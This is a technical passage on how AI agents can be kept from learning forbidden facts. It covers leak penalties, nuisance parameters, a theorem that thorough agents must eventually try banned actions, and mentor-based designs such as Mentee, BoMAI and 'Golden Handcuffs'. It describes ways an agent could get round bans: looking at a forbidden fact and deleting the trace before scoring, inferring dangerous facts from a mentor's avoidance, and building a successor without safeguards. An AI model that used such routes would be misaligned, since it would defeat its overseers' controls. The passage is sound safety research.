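At a charge just above 0.31, the agent would still look at F whenever the permitted test was unavailable, because that look earns a positive reward until the charge reaches 0.53. Even at 0.55, the agent could gain from a glimpse of F that is right only 60% of the time. The glimpse gives 0.0185 bits about A and 0.0290 bits about F, for a reward of about 0.003. Some looks at F, if brief enough, earn a positive reward at the start until the charge reaches 0.64.

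A penalty weight of 1 works however closely the questions are related. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that an observation that bears on A only through F can't give more information about A than about F, so looking at F never earns a reward above zero. Likewise, a test that bears on F only through A gives at least as much information about A as about F, so the permitted test never earns a reward below zero. The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to look at F or to avoid studying A.

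Privacy researchers study almost the same trade-off. In 2014, Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues described the "privacy funnel", the problem of releasing useful data while revealing as little as possible about a related private fact. One solution is to penalize each leaked bit, and another is to limit the total leak. If the agent may learn at most 0.2 bits about F, it can run the permitted test once, which leaks 0.173 bits, but not twice, which leaks 0.270 bits in total.

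Differential privacy, the best-known privacy method, does not need a model of the secret. It adds enough random noise to published statistics that no single person's record can change them much. This works because the statistics hardly depend on any one person. It does not hide general facts, such as that smoking causes cancer, so it would not hide F, which is a general fact.

An agent penalised for leaks therefore has to estimate how much it would learn about F from each experiment, which requires a model of F. If it wrongly believes that the answers to A and F agree 60% of the time instead of 90%, it estimates that the permitted test leaks 0.010 bits, when the true figure is 0.173. An agent that developers have kept ignorant of the field might assume the questions are unrelated and expect no penalty. To correct the estimate, somebody would have to find out how often the answers agree, which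 means answering F in at least some cases. Cutting the link requires only a way to recognise which observations concern F.

The program must also penalize the agent for information when the agent acquires it. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and the program scores only what the agent knows at the end of the run. The agent could look at F, write down the likely answer to A and delete everything else. If it then treated the note as an ordinary test of A that is right 90% of the time, it would be 82% sure of F instead of certain. Its reward would be 0.371, nearly twice the 0.191 it would get from the permitted test.

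### When the forbidden answer affects a permitted test

F can also be useful when its answer is independent of A's. Suppose the permitted test is right 95% of the time if the answer to F is no and 65% of the time if it is yes, which makes F a nuisance parameter. An agent that doesn't know F gets 0.278 bits from the test, as before. An agent that has looked at F knows how far to trust the result and gets 0.390 bits on average. Looking at F therefore adds 0.112 bits, even though F alone gives no information about A.

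Simulations show that programs rewarded only for information about targets use nuisance parameters in this way. In one of Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu's examples, a program chose the doses in a simulated 24-hour drug trial to learn how quickly the body absorbs a drug. The program earned no reward for learning how quickly each patient cleared the drug, which was a nuisance parameter. But after a first dose, it gave more of the drug sooner to patients who cleared it fast and later to those who cleared it slowly, because the best time to measure absorption depends on clearance.

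Designers could stop the agent from using F by having the program treat F as permanently unknown, but the agent's conclusions about A may then be wrong. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, call this negative interference. In their simplest example, each measurement is the sum of a target effect and a nuisance effect. If the target effect is 1 and the nuisance effect is 3, a learner convinced that the nuisance effect is close to 0 will conclude that the target effect is about 4. More measurements of the same kind would make it more confident in that wrong estimate.

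Sloman and colleagues prove that the interference can be so extreme that no finite amount of data corrects it, and that learning about the nuisance parameters is critical to reducing it. They propose also rewarding information about those parameters. This is reasonable in ordinary science, but if F is a nuisance parameter, it brings back the incentive to study F. An AI can be indifferent to F and still avoid the interference only if it has permitted tests whose results don't depend on F.

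### What permitted experiments give away

Neither repair keeps the agent from learning about F through permitted work. If the agent repeats the permitted test until it is sure of A, it gains 0.531 bits about F and can guess F's answer correctly 90% of the time. With a charge of 1, each repetition still earns a small positive reward, so the agent has a reason to continue.

The leak grows with the number of related questions the agent is allowed to answer, even if it never breaks the ban. Suppose it may answer three questions whose answers each match the answer to the forbidden question F 90% of the time and are related to one another only through F. The majority answer then matches the answer to F about 97% of the time, and with five such questions it does so about 99% of the time.

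The experiments on path-specific objectives show a similar side effect. In a simulation, a program recommended articles, and its users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Removing the program's incentive to change their preferences slowed this drift but didn't stop it, and didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Some drift occurred even when the program recommended articles at random. The method is safe only if unintended effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability.

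If the ban covers only entry, cutting the link is enough, because what leaks out through permitted tests doesn't matter. If the ban covers the answer itself, the designers need to limit the total leak, which also limits what the agent can learn about A. Under the 0.2-bit limit, the agent's answer to A would be only 80% reliable.

A targeted reward can make the problem worse if designers choose the targets carelessly. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend EPIG partly for when researchers can't label the cases they care about, for example because of privacy or ethical concerns. The program instead labels other examples that help it predict those cases. If designers included F among the targets by mistake, the agent would choose the permitted experiments that reveal the most about it.

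### The price in lost discoveries

The agent loses little from cutting the link when it can repeat its permitted test. Two tests give 0.461 bits about A and three give 0.594, so three permitted tests tell it more about A than one look at F. But if the agent can't test A directly, looking at F may be the only way to learn about A, and with the link cut, A stays unanswered.

The agent may also run an expensive trial to learn something it could mostly have inferred from other people's work. Suppose the answer to F becomes public. The permitted test now provides only 0.105 bits of information, but the agent still earns 0.278 for it because the altered beliefs don't take that answer into account.

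Penalizing leaks discourages research on everything closely related to F. With a penalty of 1, the permitted test of A earns a reward of 0.105. A weaker test of an unrelated question, right only 70% of the time, earns 0.119, so the agent works on that instead. If A's answer agreed with F's 99% of the time, the reward for testing A would fall to about 0.012. The agent would neglect the vaccine questions most closely connected to the virus's dangerous property, even though those questions may matter most in an outbreak.

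A reward tied to a list also gives the agent no credit for discoveries that nobody thought to list. Alexander Fleming was studying bacteria in 1928 when he noticed that a mould had killed some of them, which led to penicillin. An agent rewarded only for information about the bacteria would have had little reason to investigate the mould.

Lengthening the list of permitted questions can make F more attractive. Suppose the list contains ten questions that each agree with F 90% of the time and are otherwise unrelated. Summed over all ten, looking at F earns 5.31 bits of information, and a permitted test of one question earns about 1.26. Looking at F now earns about four times as much as the permitted test, up from about twice as much when A was the only question on the list. The more permitted questions a forbidden fact would help to answer, the more useful information the ban withholds, and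 the more the reward depends on the designers having found every link they need to cut.

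## Handing exploration over to a supervisor

The remedies so far change the agent's rewards or the actions it may take, but the agent still decides what to explore. Designers could let a supervisor decide instead. The main argument for this is a theorem that Cohen and colleagues published in 2020. It implies that an agent guaranteed to find the best behaviour in every environment must keep trying everything, including whatever its designers have forbidden, even without a curiosity reward.

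### Why a thorough agent tries everything

Researchers call the guarantee asymptotic optimality. An agent has it if, in any environment that a computer program could simulate, it ends up doing as well as is still possible:

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{for every computable environment } \nu$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that point on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is what the best possible policy would get from the same point. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore counts as optimal if nobody could do better from inside. (This is the strong form of the guarantee. In the weak form, only the average gap has to vanish.)

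The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever. The agent may still get the maximum reward occasionally.

With the forbidden coin F as the example, and an agent that can flip it at any time, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that the agent flips F only a limited number of times, perhaps never.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the next flip of F, after which every reward is the maximum forever. A program could simulate it, so the guarantee has to hold there too.
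3. Until the agent makes that flip, both environments give it the same experiences, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, flipping F is worth 1. The agent keeps getting less than that, by the assumption, so the gap never closes. This contradicts the guarantee.
5. The agent must therefore flip F again. The same argument applies after that flip and after every later one, so it flips F infinitely often.

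The argument holds whatever earlier flips earned. A penalty for flipping F might make the agent do it less often, but even a million penalized flips can't rule out that the next one leads to permanent riches. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal.

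### Every event happens or goes out of reach

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan has at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. An agent that tries everything carries out that plan again and again. The chance that the event hasn't happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. So every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

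They apply this to the event that the agent is destroyed. In a dangerous environment, a thorough agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it has lost any dependable way of destroying itself. (They compare this to a psychiatric hospital taking away a patient's pens.)

Suppose the event is the agent learning the forbidden fact. The agent then either learns it or loses every dependable chance of doing so. If it has a 1% chance of picking the lock of the containment room on each attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of getting in within 500 attempts. But if the staff improve the lock after each failure so that the chance halves every time, the agent's chance of ever getting in is at most 2%. The event then counts as inaccessible, because the chance per attempt has no fixed minimum above zero. A reliable veto also makes the event inaccessible, but a warning or a fine does not.

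### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem sets no deadline. The agent might take longer to get around to the forbidden experiment than the laboratory exists.

It also applies only to agents with the guarantee. An agent that simply maximises expected reward on its present beliefs can decide, as in the earlier example with a safe and a doubtful action, that another try isn't worthwhile. AIXI is one such agent, and it explores too little to correct a biased prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can alleviate this. One way to add it is Thompson sampling, where the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. But Thompson sampling has the weak form of the guarantee, so the agent will again try everything, except in situations that come up too rarely.

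A looser guarantee helps only a little. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent proven to end up within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. Such an agent could stop exploring once it was earning within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, but by the same proof, one that earned less would still have to try everything.

No practical system has either guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict what today's agents will do. It shows that designers can't build an agent that is sure to find the best behaviour everywhere and also respects a ban it is able to break.

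### Mentee: asking instead of trying

Cohen and colleagues' own answer is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor can be a person or an existing program that the designers trust. Mentee works as follows:

1. It starts with two sets of probabilities, one over possible environments and one over the policies that the mentor might be following.
2. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn, about the environment and the mentor together, if the mentor chose its next action, its next two actions, its next three, and so on.
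3. It turns these estimates into a probability of asking, $p_{\text{ask}}$.
4. With that probability, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward.
5. It updates its beliefs about the environment after every step, and its beliefs about the mentor only after steps that the mentor chose.

The formula in the third step is

$$p_{\text{ask}} = \sum_{m \ge 1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\}$$

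$V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ sets how readily it asks. The fractions in front add up to 1, and the fraction for a single step is 1/2. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and Mentee expects 2 bits from one step of mentoring, that estimate alone adds 10 percentage points to the probability of asking.

A knowledge-seeking agent uses the same quantity, information gain, as a reason to act. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes one such agent, called Inq. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and it chooses the most instructive course itself. It has the strong guarantee, so the theorem applies to it. Mentee, by contrast, asks for help when it expects to learn something.

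Mentee is guaranteed to do at least as well as its mentor in the limit, with its probability of asking the mentor falling to zero. The probability falls because Mentee, like the ideal knowledge seeker, has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues know of no agent that escapes their theorem and has a stronger guarantee in such general environments.

It isn't always safe for a learner to ask its mentor for help less and less often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a learner either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They find an exception when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a standard learning algorithm could learn.

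### The trap experiment

The researchers tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and all of these were at least five moves from the start. About a fifth of the squares were traps, and entering one gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Mentee earned more on average than Inq, two other agents with the weak guarantee, and its own mentor. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let its mentor choose on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. These figures are averages over 20 runs, and the researchers report similar results with other random seeds.

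The experiment is good evidence that a weak but careful mentor can be enough. It is weaker evidence about bans, because the traps hurt the agent itself. Mentee initially gave every square a 25% chance of being a trap, so it had its own reason to avoid unknown squares. It wouldn't have had that reason if the forbidden squares had been harmless to it.

### A human who explores for whole episodes

A related design gives the exploring to a person for longer stretches. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called BoMAI that works in separate episodes. At the start of each one, it calculates how much it would learn if a human mentor made all the choices in that episode. The mentor takes over with probability

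$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \text{IG}\}$$

where IG is the expected information gain. Otherwise BoMAI plays the whole episode itself. The guarantees resemble Mentee's. BoMAI comes to earn at least as much as the human mentor, and the probability of exploring shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$ after $i$ episodes.

The design also puts BoMAI's computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in observations and rewards and is not the mentor. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward, and any effect it had on the outside world would come too late to increase that reward. A laboratory outside the room would therefore be of no use to it.

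BoMAI also plans differently from Mentee. Mentee takes into account every environment to which it gives some probability, so learning which one is real can have value in its plans. BoMAI plans with only the most probable environment, so its plans give no value to experiments that would identify the real one. Most of its learning therefore has to come from the mentor's episodes and from whatever its own work happens to reveal.

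### A mentor beside a closed area

Asking a mentor weakens the incentive to explore a forbidden area. Suppose Mentee starts out thinking that its mentor is equally likely to favour any mix of the four coins. It then gives the mentor a one in four chance of flipping F, so F adds $0.193/4$, or about 0.048 nats, to the information it expects from asking. If the mentor makes 100 choices without touching F, the estimated chance falls to 1/104, and F adds less than 0.002 nats. The mentor's obedience therefore makes F matter less, the reverse of what happens under a count bonus.

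This covers only the steps on which Mentee asks the mentor. On its own steps Mentee maximises expected reward. In the earlier example where the task was to collect heads, an agent with many thousands of flips ahead found F worth trying for the task alone. The mentor's avoidance of F doesn't deter Mentee, because Mentee keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world. It can be sure that the mentor never flips F and still expect F to land heads half the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could still lead it into disaster while it pursues reward.

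The mentor also has to stay out of the closed area. If Mentee asks for help on 6.7% of 10,000 steps, the mentor makes about 670 choices. A mentor who strays into the closed area once in 1,000 choices has a 49% chance of entering it at least once.

In one respect this is less demanding than a veto. A person with a veto has to recognise a dangerous plan when an agent proposes it, whereas a mentor only has to avoid carrying one out. Cohen and colleagues argue that in complex environments a mentor may never take some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor couldn't identify them as dangerous. That works for a physical disaster that takes many steps, but less well for a forbidden question, because an ordinary experiment can bear on the answer without the mentor noticing. Knowing where the boundary lies is also as hard for a mentor as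 for the designers of a penalty.

A mentor who does know the boundary gives it away. In the earlier example, vetoed experiments revealed which four of 200 mutations were dangerous, and a mentor can reveal the same four by avoiding them. A mentor who picks at random among the 196 harmless ones needs about 1,150 choices, on average, to try them all. Anyone who has watched and knows that there are four dangerous mutations can then name them. Mentee would record only that its mentor never picks those four, but an agent that connected this with the biology could infer that they are dangerous. Mentee is more likely to ask its mentor the more it expects to learn about the mentor, so it would keep watching until the pattern was clear.

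The agent may also draw conclusions that the mentor misses. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter suspect that no person comes close to learning everything their own observations could teach them, so they expect BoMAI to become far better than its mentor. Given enough relevant data, they suggest, it could propose groundbreaking cancer research even if the mentor were not very good at studying cancer. This is speculation about an ideal reasoner, but the same reasoning applies to bird flu. A mentor could run a hundred harmless experiments, each of which any committee would approve, and the agent could work out the forbidden mutations from the results.

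Finally, the agent may miss whatever the mentor never tries. If there were a permitted fifth coin that always landed heads but the mentor always ignored it, Mentee would find this out only if its own calculations made a flip look worthwhile. Its guarantee would hold even if it never found out, because the guarantee compares it only with the mentor.

### Agents that expect the worst of anything new

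Later designs try to close the gap that remains when Mentee acts on its own. The simplest idea, used in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), is for the agent to ask for help unless its state is close to one it has asked about before. This agent would ask at the containment-room door if the door was unfamiliar, while Mentee might not ask because it expects the mentor to walk past. But the method depends on how closeness is measured. If the door counts as close to ordinary doors the agent has already asked about, the agent won't ask.

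In the proof of the try-everything theorem, an asymptotically optimal agent can't dismiss the possibility that an untried action gives the maximum reward forever. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that instead can't dismiss the possibility that the action gives no reward forever. The agent collects its most probable world models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its beliefs, judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst, and defers to a mentor if every plan looks worthless or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

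If an event $E$ has never happened, one of those models may be exactly like the real world except that all reward stops once $E$ happens. Nothing the agent has seen counts against that model. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability it gave that model at the start. If it gave the model 1 in 1,000 and considers all but a millionth of its beliefs, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it.

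*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect more simply. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from it.

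In the main theorem, random handovers become rare slowly. At step $t$, a new one starts with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, mentors would still make about 70% of the choices around step one million, and about a quarter around step one billion.

Their safety theorem shows that the agent is never the first to cause $E$, provided that

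$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise $E$, and $C$ is a constant. If the mentors do cause $E$, the protection weakens each time it happens. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so the agent can't be the first to achieve something simple to describe that is beyond its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent can't be computed exactly, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be powerless to stop.

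A short program can detect a flip of F, so a moderate $L$ could be enough to keep the agent from flipping it. $E$ could also be a state of knowledge, such as having enough evidence to identify the dangerous mutations, but a program that detected this would need to contain a lot of virology. Even if that program were only 1,000 bits long, $L$ would have to exceed $2^{1000}$.

An agent with an $L$ that large would hardly ever act for itself. It hands control to a mentor at any moment that a short enough program can single out, and a program can single out a moment by counting steps. A program that stops at step one billion, for example, takes about 40 bits plus a constant. Ebtekar and Cohen's bounds therefore imply that the mentor would make every choice for as long as any real laboratory could run.
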